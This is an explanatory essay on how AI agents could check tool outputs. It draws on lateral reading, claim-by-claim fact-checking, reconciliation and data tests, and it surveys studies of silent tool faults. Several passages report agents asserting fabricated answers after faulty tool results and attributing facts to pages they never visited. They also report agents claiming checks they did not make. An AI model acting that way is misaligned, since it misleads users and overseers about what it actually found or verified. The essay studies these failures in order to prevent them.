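# What AI agents can learn from how fact-checkers, accountants, reviewers and data engineers check information

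## Why would an AI agent need to check what its tools return?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database, a calculator or another model, and reading what they return. The agent writes a request (the *tool call*). Ordinary software around the model (the *harness*) runs the call and passes the result back as text (the *tool output*). The agent usually has no other view of the system behind the tool, so a wrong output can lead to a wrong payment or a wrong figure in a report. Fact-checkers, accountants, second reviewers and data engineers also work from records they did not make themselves, and they have routines for dealing with this problem, some of them centuries old.

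Suppose a user asks how many of the 2024 books in a library catalogue are in Portuguese. The agent sends the catalogue's search service two conditions, `year=2024` and `lang=pt`. But the second field is named `language`, so the service ignores that condition, counts every book from 2024 and returns 18,412 instead of the right answer, 307. The reply has the usual format and a success status code, and the agent tells the user that the catalogue holds 18,412 books in Portuguese from 2024.

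Some services deliberately ignore query parameters they do not recognise. RIPE Atlas' *Generic Query Parameters*, a page of the manual for an internet-measurement network, explains that the service silently ignores unknown parameters and sends back a "regular" response, because some client programs add meaningless parameters of their own. NCBI, the US centre that runs the programming interface to the biomedical catalogue PubMed, likewise warns that its service generally ignores "inappropriate parameters". In *When an invalid query parameter variable is attempted* (2020), a forum thread on a standard for health records, Lloyd McKenzie called ignoring such parameters the recommended behaviour, since a server that refused the query would force the client to rewrite it and filter the data locally. An agent can therefore get a wrong number from a working tool, because the service ignored part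 of its query.

A time-out or a refused permission is an announced error, which comes with a message the agent can read. A *silent fault* is a tool failure that gives no error message and returns a plausible but wrong or incomplete result. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) studied such faults in *Tools Fail* by having language models solve arithmetic problems with a deliberately broken calculator. The models often accepted its answers, though a short warning in the prompt made them more doubtful. Arithmetic is a fairly easy test because a model can estimate the answer itself. An agent in the middle of a longer job often has no such estimate to check a tool's result against.

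### How often agents notice a silent fault

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much the error message matters. The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks from a public test of tool use, set in simulated environments such as file systems, travel-booking services and trading accounts. Software between the agent and its tools injected at most one fault per trial. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error: a time-out, a tool that had disappeared, and a renamed parameter that made the service reject the call. The fourth kind let the call succeed but altered the content while keeping its form, such as by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list. Six models ran 1,920 trials, some with no fault. Another model, which was not told which fault, if any, had been injected, then judged from the agent's next words whether the agent had treated the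 result as a problem.

Agents complained of a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of trials where the call had worked and nothing was wrong. Some of the complaints in the faulty trials would therefore have come anyway. If groundless complaints are equally common with and without a fault, a rough correction is to look only at the trials where the agent would otherwise not have complained. In those trials, an explicit error prompted a complaint about 88% of the time and a plausible wrong value about 44%. The estimate for wrong values is imprecise because the same 24 tasks recur throughout, and the 95% interval around the uncorrected 58.8% runs from 45.7% to 71.2%.

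The three explicit errors had detection rates within a point of one another, though they call for quite different remedies. An agent can recognise them without knowing the subject, but to catch an altered value it has to compare the value with something else, such as a fuel reading with the size of the tank, or a list with its own length a few steps earlier. Kraishan paired each "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, with an ordinary model from the same family, and the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often. When a line added to the prompt told the agent to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what it expected, detection of silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. This was one sentence tried on two models, so it does not settle what instructions can do, but it does show that developers can't safely assume such a line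 will help.

*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how wrong tool results affect an agent's final answer. Its 167 test cases were built from nine e-commerce workflows in use at a company. Each case starts the agent partway through a recorded job and has three versions, which share the same history but differ in one value. That value is either correct, plausible but wrong, or replaced by an overt failure. Ten models were tested, including Claude-Opus-4.8 and GPT-5.5. They solved 72% to 83% of tasks with the correct value, 51% to 56% with the overt failure, and 28% to 40% with the plausible wrong value, so every model did better with no value than with a wrong one.

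One case shows how a single wrong value spreads. An agent running on the model GLM-5.2 had to decide whether to recommend finance or pet content to a user. The request mentioned an interest in news about a battery manufacturer, and the user's reading history contained a long visit to an article on stocks. In the silent-error version, the history wrongly filed that article under "Pet" and "Cat", so the agent took the long reading time as strong evidence of an interest in pets. It then looked up the user's short videos, which were about comedy, daily life and public speaking. None concerned pets or finance, but the agent counted the lack of finance videos as evidence for pets. It recommended canned cat food and cat litter.

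In every RITE case, the agent could have recovered the true value by calling the same tool again, but agents rarely did. Depending on the model, they flagged an anomaly and took some remedial action in 21% to 34% of the silent-error runs. When they noticed an anomaly, they solved 66% of tasks if they called the original tool again and 39% if they didn't. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also had three of the models consider whether each result was trustworthy before using it. The models then noticed more anomalies and called the tool again more often, but they solved only slightly more tasks, and Claude-Opus-4.8 solved no more than before. Some agents fetched the right value but later overrode it with their own rule of thumb.

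The absolute success rates in RITE are probably too low. An automatic judge scored the answers, and in a sample of 100 runs it accepted 69 where most human readers accepted 89. It applied the same standard to all three versions, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single percentage. The models will also become outdated, but larger models alone may not eliminate the problem. In the tests in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), tolerance of faults improved with model scale 3.66 times more slowly than basic task performance did.

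### Why agents sometimes recover anyway

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether agents recover from a wrong tool output, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. The experimenters took runs in which the agent had answered correctly, replaced one tool output on which the answer depended, and let the agent continue from there with tools that worked normally. Across 3,175 such runs on three models, 87.5% of those judged still reached the right answer. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%. This seems to weaken the case for checking, but in 54.8% of the judged runs the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that earlier evidence had been wrong. Agents often remarked on missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but usually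 not on wrong evidence that read well.

In this study, in RITE and in Kraishan's experiment, the fault occurred once and a correct answer was available afterwards. That alone therefore cannot explain why success halved in one experiment and held up in another. The difference more likely depends on whether the agent comes across the correct answer without looking for it. An agent working on a HotpotQA question keeps searching anyway, and the next page may correct the last. In RITE, the agent got the true value only if it decided to ask for it again, and the task was written so that the answer depended on that value. Starting from runs that had already succeeded also favours questions the model finds easy. Kraishan's figures differ for another reason. Agents that met a silent fault ended in the same final state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, only slightly below the 63.3% agreement between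 two fault-free runs. That measure covers what the agent changed in its simulated environment, so it misses a wrong number that the agent only passes on to the user.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, directly varied the reliability of later search results, again on HotpotQA. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct one. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 44.8 with genuine search results, 39.1 when only the first result was wrong, 22.3 when the searches returned no evidence, and 4.7 when they kept returning wrong evidence. The larger GPT-4o scored 52.7 with no evidence, so it could answer many of the questions from memory. Yet it fell to 2.8 when the searches kept returning wrong evidence. Even on Wikipedia-based questions, where memory helps, it did not protect the model from repeated bad results.

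Models can't check most business data against memory, and many faults persist when a query is repeated. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on real files and databases and injected several faults, including truncated results that stayed truncated on a second attempt. In 38.3% of the runs with that fault, the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. That figure includes runs in which the truncation happened to change nothing. One agent reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750 because it had received only half the rows. When the system instead refused permission to read a file, 78.1% of runs ended with no answer or an honest report that the data were unavailable. The catalogue count resembles the truncated table, because repeating the query returns 18,412 again and no model has the figure 307 in its memory.

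### What the professions built their routines to catch

Fact-checkers worry about sources that look trustworthy but aren't. Their best-known method for checking web pages is lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out what others say about it. Editorial desks also check a finished text claim by claim, because it can misstate a good source.

Accountants expect people to copy figures wrongly or forget them. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts so that total debits equal total credits, and a mistake on one side makes the totals unequal. In reconciliation, accountants compare two separately kept records of the same facts, such as a firm's cash book and its bank statement, and must explain every difference.

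Four-eyes review is meant to catch mistakes and deliberate wrongdoing by one person acting alone. An action such as a large payment takes effect only after someone who did not prepare it approves it.

Among these professions, data engineers fear the error closest to a silent fault, in which a batch of data arrives on time and in the right format but with half its rows missing. They write data tests, which automatically check that a batch meets a stated condition, and run them before anyone uses the data.

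Some of this work is plainly mechanical, and some depends on skills that practitioners cannot fully explain. One way to sort the two is to try describing a practice as a trigger (the situation that calls for a check), a step (the action to take), a comparison (what the result should agree with) and a consequence (what follows if it doesn't), and then see what the description leaves out.

For the catalogue, the agent checks any count from a query with more than one condition by repeating the query without the second condition. If both counts are 18,412, either every book from 2024 is in Portuguese or the service ignored the language condition. The agent doesn't report the number until it finds the right field name. If it can't find the name, it *abstains*, meaning it reports that it could not establish the answer.

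A programmer could build all of this into the harness. The software in *Outcome Monitors* (2026), for example, attaches a note to any tool output that fails a check, listing the tool, the property tested, the place in the output, and the expected and observed values. Deciding what happens after a failed check needs as much care as the check itself. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a filter that rejected nearly all the corrupted search results, the model's answers improved only a little because it had nothing better to use instead.

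The check leaves two small but awkward problems in the catalogue case. Somebody had to suspect that a search service might drop a condition before anyone could write the check. Equal counts also don't always mean that a condition was dropped, as in the catalogue of a publisher in Lisbon, and the rule doesn't explain how to tell when they do.

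## How do fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar source, and can an agent do the same?

A fact-checker who reads laterally glances at an unfamiliar page, then opens new browser tabs to look up the organisation behind it. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, contrast this with vertical reading, which means staying on the site and looking for signs of quality, such as references or a professional design. An agent has the same choice whenever a search returns a page from an unfamiliar publisher.

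Wineburg and McGrew watched 45 people evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. Ten were fact-checkers at news and political fact-checking organisations, ten were historians with doctorates and university posts, and 25 were first-year students at Stanford University. The historians were included because judging sources is a large part of their job, though most of them work with printed documents. Before every task, the researchers reminded participants that they could search the web and open any page. The fact-checkers reached the best conclusions in all three tasks that the paper describes.

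| Average result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatricians: score for the College's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Paediatricians: score for the Academy's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Paediatricians: time before leaving the College's first page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Minimum wage: score (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Minimum wage: time to find the institute behind the site | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
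| Minimum wage: share who found the firm behind the institute | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Lawsuit: score (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Lawsuit: time to find who paid | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

### Two organisations of paediatricians

In the first task, participants compared articles about bullying on the websites of the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy is the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, with 64,000 members, and publishes the field's leading journal. The College, which has an estimated 200 to 500 members, broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Its article advised schools against treating any group of pupils as especially likely to be bullied. Participants had up to five minutes per site. They earned two points for a correct and specific description of the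 organisation, one for a vague description and none for a wrong one.

Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Five historians did not clearly choose between the two, and 15 of the 25 students chose the College. Two historians and nine students never left the College's first page, so the times in the table exclude them.

The College's article had an abstract, a doctor's name and a list of references, and seven of the ten historians remarked on the references. Looking for references makes sense with an academic journal, whose editors and reviewers have already looked at them, but anyone can put a reference list on a web page. Six of the College's ten references were to refereed journals, and the others included an online dictionary and two Yahoo News blogs. Even a real reference doesn't show that an article represents its source fairly. Francis Collins, a former director of the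 US National Institutes of Health, had complained that the College quoted his book out of context.

Students more often mentioned the logo, the clear layout or the lack of advertisements. One thought a ".org" address might mean government funding.

One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before typing its name into Google. He read on Wikipedia that the group had formed to protest the Academy's support for adoption by gay couples, and returned to the article after a minute and twenty seconds. He stopped at the advice that "no group should be singled out", which he now read as a reference to gay pupils and pupils of colour. He said he would never have known this from the article alone. Wineburg and McGrew use the term *taking bearings* for finding out where a source stands before reading it closely.

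### Tracing the owner of minimumwage.com

The second task used an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that raising American wages to Danish levels would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created the institute. Neither minimumwage.com nor the institute's own website mentions the firm.

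The fact-checker whom the paper calls Checker A needed a little over two minutes to work this out:

1. She looked at the article for six seconds and clicked "About", where she found the institute's name.
2. She opened the institute's site in a new tab, spent three seconds on its home page and read its description of itself. "This is profoundly not helpful," she said.
3. About half a minute into the task, she searched Google for the institute's name.
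4. She read the short extracts under the results, skipped the first four and opened an entry on SourceWatch, a website about public relations and lobbying. It described the institute as one of several front groups created by a PR firm.
5. The entry quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute's address and seen no evidence of an office. She followed the citation to a National Public Radio story and searched the text for the institute's name to confirm the quotation.
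6. She then returned to minimumwage.com and concluded that it looked legitimate but was advancing an agenda.

Historian K also tried to leave the site, about a minute into the task. She typed its name as `minimum wage.com`, with a space and without quotation marks, and Google returned a whole page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Adding `conservative?` to the query did not help, and she went back to judge the site by its own research page. Her first query is a human example of a silent fault, because she had no sign that the results all came from the same interested party.

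The third task asked who had paid the legal costs of nine Californian pupils who sued over teachers' job protections. The answer was David Welch, a technology entrepreneur whose organisation, Students Matter, backed the case. Students found his name fastest, often on a website run by one of the parties to the dispute. One student took it from a teachers' union site after 34 seconds without commenting on who ran it. A fact-checker took 50 seconds and spent nearly 20 of them reading the results page before she opened anything, which Wineburg and McGrew call *click restraint*. She passed over three results connected to Students Matter, opened Wikipedia and three news reports, and confirmed the name in the *Washington Post*. One historian went straight to the court documents, as his training would suggest, and spent almost three minutes in a file that does not contain Welch's name.

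The sample was small, and two of the ten historians worked much like the fact-checkers. The minimum-wage scores also partly measure lateral reading itself, because full marks required finding a firm that the site does not mention. The paediatric task is better evidence for the method because it asked for a judgment about each organisation, and the fact-checkers also correctly judged the one that was what it appeared to be.

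### Lateral reading as steps for an agent

An agent with a search tool could easily make most of Checker A's clicks. The table shows how a developer might write down the method and what the agent or developer would still need to know.

| Step | What an agent or its harness could do | Prior knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice an unfamiliar source | Compare the web address with a list of sources that someone has already assessed | Which sources belong on the list |
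| Leave it | Start a search before reading the page closely | None |
| Search for its owner and funding | Put the organisation's exact name in quotation marks and add "funding" or "who is behind" | Whether the named owner may have an owner of its own |
| Set aside its own pages | Remove results from the site and from any owner already found | Which other sites the same people run |
| Choose among results before opening any | Read the addresses and extracts on the whole first page | Which publishers are independent and usually accurate |
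| Return with context | Reread the claim in the light of who published it | What that publisher would have reason to leave out |

The harness could have caught Historian K's mistake without any knowledge of lobbying, by counting how many results came from the site under investigation and requiring a new query if they all did. The fourth step gets harder when an owner has several websites. Removing results from minimumwage.com would still leave results from the institute's site, unless the agent had read the "About" page and added the institute to the list of sites to remove.

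Prior knowledge matters most when choosing results. The fact-checkers knew the political leanings of many news sites, and they knew that nonprofit status does not make an organisation impartial. They also used this knowledge to decide when to stop checking. Any page used to check a source is itself a source, so an agent could go on checking indefinitely. Checker A stopped when she reached a reporter's first-hand account carried by a national broadcaster. A language model has learned a lot about well-known publishers from its training text, but that is less likely to help with a new or obscure one.

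Lateral reading is also limited to checking whether a publisher deserves trust, and a trustworthy publisher's service may still answer the wrong question. The library catalogue that ignored the language condition could belong to an excellent library, and checking the library's reputation would not correct the count.

### Teaching the method, and when searching backfires

People can learn lateral reading from written instructions and practice, at least in the short term. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared sections of a first-year civics course at a large American university with open admissions. In five sections, 136 students had three classes on fact-checking, three more classes practising on material about immigration, and three online assignments. The 94 students in four other sections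 took the usual course. Four instructors each taught both kinds of section.

The lessons turned the method into short "moves": look for trusted coverage of the claim, find the original, investigate the source, and start the search again if it turns up nothing useful. Some included an exact technique, such as adding the word "Wikipedia" to a search for an organisation's name. At the end, students who took these lessons were more likely than the others to read laterally and to judge correctly whether online material was trustworthy. Those who attempted more of the assignments benefited more, while general knowledge about the media at the start made no difference. Brodsky and colleagues tested the students in week 10 of the same term, so the trial doesn't show whether the habit lasted. They also describe an earlier pilot by McGrew and colleagues, in which students made modest gains after two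 sessions.

The course also taught students to check anything that provoked a strong emotion. An agent would need a different trigger, such as a web address missing from a list of known publishers.

Many university libraries teach checklists instead. A common one is the CRAAP test, which asks about a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Wineburg and McGrew object that such lists, some with as many as 30 questions, direct attention to features that a site's owner controls. The Employment Policies Institute would do well on many of these checklists, since it had a ".org" address and charitable status. The fact-checkers never used one. However, neither study compared lateral reading directly with a checklist, and Brodsky and colleagues' control group took the ordinary civics course. A model can fill in a checklist without making another search, which is tempting for a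 developer but means that the checklist adds no outside evidence.

Searching can also mislead. Aslett and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that searching online to evaluate a false news story can make people more likely to believe it when the search results are poor. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding as one reason for building a system to help readers. Agents face a similar danger. In the HotpotQA experiment described earlier, models answered much worse when every search returned wrong evidence than when searches returned nothing.

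This finding counts more against the instruction "search before you believe it" than against lateral reading. Someone who pastes a false headline into a search engine may get back other pages that repeat it. The fact-checkers instead searched for the organisation behind a page and chose carefully among the results. An agent told only to search more would miss the careful selection that protected the fact-checkers from bad results.

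### Systems that ask a reader's questions

Researchers have been building software for lateral reading since at least 2023, when Dake Zhang and Ronak Pradeep made ReadProbe. This demonstration used a language model to write questions about a text, then searched the web and wrote answers that cited their sources. In *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness*, Zhang (2026) traces how the project led to two shared tests at TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, where research teams run their systems on the same tasks and human assessors score the results. In both tests, the systems had to supply the questions and background that a careful reader would want, and leave the verdict on the article to the reader.

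For the first test, described by Zhang, Smucker and Clarke in *Overview of the TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track*, each system read 50 news articles. For each article it wrote ten questions that a reader should ask before trusting it, with the most important first. Assessors graded every question from −1 (flawed) to 4 (excellent), and a flawed question counted as 0. The score gives more weight to questions near the top of the list:

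score = Σ [grade ÷ log₂(p + 1)] ÷ Σ [4 ÷ log₂(p + 1)]

Here *p* is the question's place in the list, from 1 to 10, and the second sum is the total for ten excellent questions. The first question's grade counts in full, and the tenth's counts at about 29%. The best of 19 entries scored 0.735.

In the second task, systems had to find documents that answered such questions among about 87 million web pages. The best entry scored 0.700 on a similar scale, and a simple keyword search scored 0.511. Some of the failures resembled Historian K's. For the question "Does the 100-page report from Moab City exist?", keyword searches found almost nothing useful, but after a model added the names of people in the news story, the search found at least six very useful documents. The organisers also tried using a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to judge whether documents were useful. It agreed with the human assessors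 only slightly more often than chance would predict, and it tended to accept documents that they considered useless.

The 2024 question scores look fairly good, but assessors were grading questions a system had given them, and a question can seem sensible even when a better one is missing. For the 2025 test, which Zhang, Smucker and Clarke describe in *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*, the assessors did their own research first. Three of them independently used the open web to investigate each of 30 articles, sometimes for several hours. One of the three then merged their notes into a list of at most ten questions with short answers. A question that a reader "has to know" was worth 4 points, a "good to know" question 2 and a "nice to know" question 1.

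Systems again wrote ten questions per article. The assessors compared these with their own list and gave 1 for a very similar question, 0.5 for a similar one and 0 otherwise:

score = Σ (weight of expert question × best match among the system's ten) ÷ Σ weights

For an article in *The Verge* about Epic Games' lawsuit against Apple, one expert question was "What is The Verge?", with a weight of 4. A system that asked who owned *The Verge* earned all 4 points. In a second task, systems wrote a report of up to 250 words and earned credit for each expert answer it contained. The question about *The Verge* had three short answers, so a report that partly gave one of them earned 0.5 ÷ 3 × 4, or about 0.67 points.

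On this measure, the best of 37 sets of questions scored 0.354. Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial research agent, wrote it using the assessors' instructions, which the organisers had supplied. ChatGPT 5 Pro's set scored 0.231 with the same instructions, and the best set from a participating team, which used GPT-5, scored 0.307. The best report scored 0.230. The reports fell short mostly by leaving out what the experts considered important. They seldom contradicted the experts, and even the worst entry scored only 0.025 on a separate scale for contradictions.

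Some of the shortfall comes from the rules. Reports had to be short and cite a fixed collection of older web pages, while the assessors had searched the live web. For the question task, the organisers removed any question that asked two things at once, even if it was a system's best match. Scores for single articles can also be unstable. Alwasiak and colleagues' score for their questions about one article fell from 0.433 to 0.125 when the organisers adjusted the scoring.

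In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), Zhang, Smucker and Clarke also worked out how well all the entries would have done together, by taking the closest match to each expert question from any entry. This hypothetical combined system scored high on most articles, far above the typical single entry, and would still have needed no more than ten questions. Current models can therefore write most of the questions that experts want answered, but each system writes a different subset of them.

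The organisers may be too hopeful in treating this gap as room for improvement. The 37 entries supplied up to 370 questions about each article, and the combined system chose among them using the experts' list, which a real system would not have. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke found no template that suited every article, because what experts wanted to know depended on the kind of article. A developer can instruct an agent to ask who owns the publisher, but nobody has yet written a rule for deciding when the owner matters more than a statistic in the article.

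### Whether agents investigate on their own

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how models choose between conflicting sources, takes two terms from research on human readers. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, while reputed credibility rests on what third parties report about the source. Lateral reading replaces presumed credibility with reputed credibility.

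Chat agents appear to favour well-known sites. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared the pages that agents cited with all the pages their searches returned. The cited pages came from sites that ranked higher in Tranco, a list of websites by popularity. The study treats a high rank as a sign of authority, but many people visit unreliable sites too, and a small specialist site may be the best source on its subject. Citing popular sites also doesn't show that the agent investigated them. People can exploit such habits by planting misleading pages, a risk that *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) aims to measure.

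A developer can supply some of the missing knowledge as data. Alwasiak and colleagues gave their DRAGUN system a published set of trust scores for web domains and, in one setting, kept only relevant documents from domains that scored at least 0.7. Domains missing from the set received a 0. This is cautious, but it treats an unknown source as a bad one, whereas a fact-checker would start investigating it. Their entry scored 0.145 for questions and 0.078 for reports. These results are weak evidence about the filter itself, because the team used a small model and ran out of time to include a planned correction step.

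*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) is that year's closest test of whether agents investigate unprompted. Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided cases on copies of Wikipedia, a Reddit-style forum and an online shop's administration pages. What the agent saw first often pointed to the wrong decision, and the decisive evidence was on other pages. The test concerns hidden evidence more than a publisher's reputation, but the agent must still doubt a plausible page and look elsewhere.

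In the Wikipedia cases, the agent had to decide whether to accept a suspicious edit, and the evidence was spread over three or four articles. Most models visited about 30% of the required pages. That figure overstates how much they checked, because it can include the agent's starting page, and the agents rarely went on to the other articles. In the shop and forum cases, they navigated more but often missed the important detail on the pages they opened. Across all the cases, 12.6% of runs contained invented facts, some attributed to pages the agent had never visited. An agent's statement that it has checked a source is therefore weak evidence, and the harness's record of the pages it opened is better evidence.

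Sakib and colleagues then added hints about where to look, such as telling the agent to check a user's actual comments. The researchers wrote these hints knowing the answers, so they were more specific than any general instruction could be. The share of required pages that agents visited rose by 16 percentage points in the shop cases and 9 in the forum cases, and their decisions improved by 11.4 and 7.9 points. On Wikipedia that share rose by only 3.2 points, and decisions did not improve on average. Five of the eight models decided worse than before.

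Sakib and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia cases were harder because the agent had to overrule an article that read well and cited real sources, but they did not test this explanation separately. If they are right, the last step of lateral reading needs as much attention as the search, because an agent can find the contrary evidence and still side with the page it read first.

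## How does a fact-checking desk test every claim in a finished text?

A magazine's fact-checking desk starts work when an article is nearly finished. A checker who did not write the article looks for evidence behind every factual statement, including those from reliable sources, because a writer can misread a good source or miscopy a number. An agent's draft answer can contain the same mistakes. Most newsrooms have no such desk, and according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reporters are far more often solely responsible for checking their own stories.

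### The annotated draft and the source file

Before the check begins, the writer links the text to its evidence. *We need fact-checkers more than ever. Here’s how to work with one*, by the journalist Kim Cross (2025), lists what a magazine writer gives the checker: contact details for everyone interviewed, recordings and transcripts, copies of all other sources, and the calculations behind the writer's own figures. If Cross writes that a character wore a blue dress, she submits a photograph of the character in that dress. While drafting, she adds footnotes that link to her sources and highlights the relevant passages so the checker does not have to read each document in full. The Open Notebook's *Sample Annotation for Fact-Checking* also gives the time in the recording for every direct quotation and uses a separate kind of note for facts from the author's own experience.

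Cross checked facts as an intern at *SHAPE* magazine. She phoned sources, read them the facts one at a time without the sentences they came from, and struck through each fact when the source confirmed it.

In *Word by Word, Line by Line* (2023), Yvonne Rolzhausen describes how she checked a passage from Graeme Wood's 2015 *Atlantic* article about the Islamic State. She read the piece several times, went through the sources with Wood, and asked what worried him most. She then underlined every fact in red pencil, marked the legally risky passages for triple-checking, and ticked off each fact as she confirmed it.

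Rolzhausen's phone calls changed the text. Wood had attributed a claim to friends of Musa Cerantonio, an Australian known for guiding foreigners who wanted to join the group. Cerantonio told Rolzhausen that the source was someone he talked to in chat rooms, not a friend. Wood realised who this was, and the revised line described the person as a Western convert in the group's ranks.

The draft also said that the group's leaders would "remove themselves from Islam" if they failed to appoint a caliphate. This matched what Cerantonio had told Wood. But two other people quoted in the article, a preacher who supported the group and a Princeton scholar, thought the wording was too strong, and Cerantonio softened his position when Rolzhausen asked him about it.

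Rolzhausen discusses every problem with the author and tries to suggest new wording. If she can't think of an easy correction, she suspects she hasn't fully understood the problem and keeps digging. A short article takes a few hours to check, and a complex one with legal risks can take months.

### Which facts journalists choose to check

Reporters who check their own work are more selective. For *Verification as a Strategic Ritual* (2013), Ivor Shapiro and three colleagues asked 28 Canadian journalists to reconstruct how they had verified a particular newspaper story. The journalists took most care over names, numbers and other concrete details, and almost all asked sources to spell their names. For other statements, they often relied on one person's word. They also tended not to verify what sources said about their own lives, because they saw no need or had no practical way to do so.

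The journalism institute Poynter (2013) quotes the paper's summary that reporters check a small fact that is easy to check, but "a larger but greyer assertion, not so much", unless it is defamatory. Half the journalists had recently won an award, and all of them described their habits from memory, so everyday checking may well be less thorough. The researchers also noted that many journalism textbooks barely mention verification, so a developer who wants to copy the practice has no standard manual to start from.

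Barnoy and Reich (2019), in *The When, Why, How and So-What of Verifications*, compared news items that reporters had verified with items they had not. Reporters mostly decided whether to verify by weighing risks and opportunities. They relied on their sources unless they came across a "defeater", a belief or piece of evidence that counts against the source. An agent that accepts every tool output unless it sees an error message follows much the same policy, which works badly when a tool fails without one.

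### Rolling Stone: the checker's question went unanswered

In November 2014, *Rolling Stone* published "A Rape on Campus", in which a student called Jackie described a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity. The magazine effectively retracted her account within three weeks, and a police investigation later found "no substantive basis" for it. The magazine asked Columbia University's journalism school to find out what had gone wrong. The investigators had access to the reporter's records and to drafts of the article, according to *How Columbia Journalism School conducted this investigation*. They published their findings in 2015 as *Rolling Stone’s investigation*. Both pieces appeared in the Columbia Journalism Review.

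The magazine's checker spent more than four hours on the phone with Jackie, reviewing every detail. Jackie corrected her on some points, which made the account more convincing. But the call was a second interview with the person whose account needed checking.

The article quoted Ryan, one of three friends who had met Jackie on the night in question, scornfully refusing to be interviewed. The reporter, Sabrina Rubin Erdely, had heard about this refusal only from Jackie. The checker marked on a draft that nobody had interviewed Ryan and asked, "Any way we can confirm with him?" Erdely and her editor decided to leave the passage unchanged. The checker did not raise the matter with the head of her department, who read the final draft and did not object. Ryan later told the Columbia investigators that he had never had that conversation with Jackie. All three friends would have spoken to the magazine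 and denied saying the words Jackie attributed to them.

The desk also failed to check the allegations with the people they concerned. Erdely had asked the fraternity for comment without giving the date or details, and the checker relied on that correspondence. After publication, the fraternity checked its records and reported that it had held no party that night. It also found that no member had worked as a lifeguard at the university pool, the job the alleged ringleader supposedly held.

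The account seemed to have several sources. The checker believed that the university accepted it, but the university had reached no conclusion. A university employee who had mentioned it to a Senate committee and a former suitemate who remembered hearing it had both heard it from Jackie. An agent can make the same mistake by counting three web pages that repeat one press release as three sources.

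The head of checking maintained that the magazine's policies had not failed and that people had made exceptions because of the subject. The Columbia investigators thought firmer rules might have prevented the error, such as one requiring reporters and checkers to share specific allegations with the people accused.

### Der Spiegel: only the author could confirm the claim

The German magazine *Der Spiegel* had a large documentation department that checked every text, yet its reporter Claas Relotius published invented people and scenes for years before the magazine exposed him in December 2018. A three-person commission investigated, and *Der Spiegel* published its report, *Der Fall Relotius*, in 2019. Commission member Brigitte Fehrle later wrote in *The Relotius Scandal* that almost all of his texts were incorrect or completely falsified.

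Relotius steered the checkers towards minor points. He asked them to recheck a detail he claimed to be unsure about, and told them not to bother with another, saying he had it from the local police. When nobody could verify a claim, he cited his own observations or files he said he had seen on the spot, so the checkers could trace the claim only to Relotius himself.

The story that ended Relotius's career was about a militia on the US–Mexican border. His co-author, Juan Moreno, discovered that the man Relotius called Chris Jaeger appeared in the *New York Times* as Chris Maloof. Moreno sent his evidence in confidence to the checker, who replied that he was responsible only for normal text verification and otherwise had to believe the author. But Moreno had found the discrepancy in published American sources, so a routine check might have found it too.

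Moreno then travelled to Arizona and showed Tim Foley, another man in the story, a photograph of Relotius. Foley said he did not know him. Maloof said the same, and his hands did not have the tattoos Relotius had described.

When the editors confronted Relotius, he showed them an email on his phone from Foley's wife that seemed to prove he had interviewed Foley. The editors opened his work account, found the original email, and discovered that he had altered it. In the original, she asked how he could write a long story about the militia without having been there.

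At both magazines, other people were less careful because they knew a desk was checking the facts. A team from *Der Spiegel*'s television company found that parts of another Relotius story did not match what they had learned in Iraq, but did not investigate further, partly because they assumed the documentation department had checked it. *Rolling Stone*'s managing editor trusted the checkers to resolve the gaps in Erdely's reporting. Users could also become less careful with an agent's answer if the agent labels it "verified".

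### The routine as an agent's final pass

Agents have one advantage over reporters here, because the harness can keep a complete record of every tool call and its output. Before sending an answer, the agent or a second model could work through the draft as follows:

1. List every factual claim in the draft.
2. Attach each claim to the tool output it came from.
3. Reopen that output in the harness's record and compare it with the claim.
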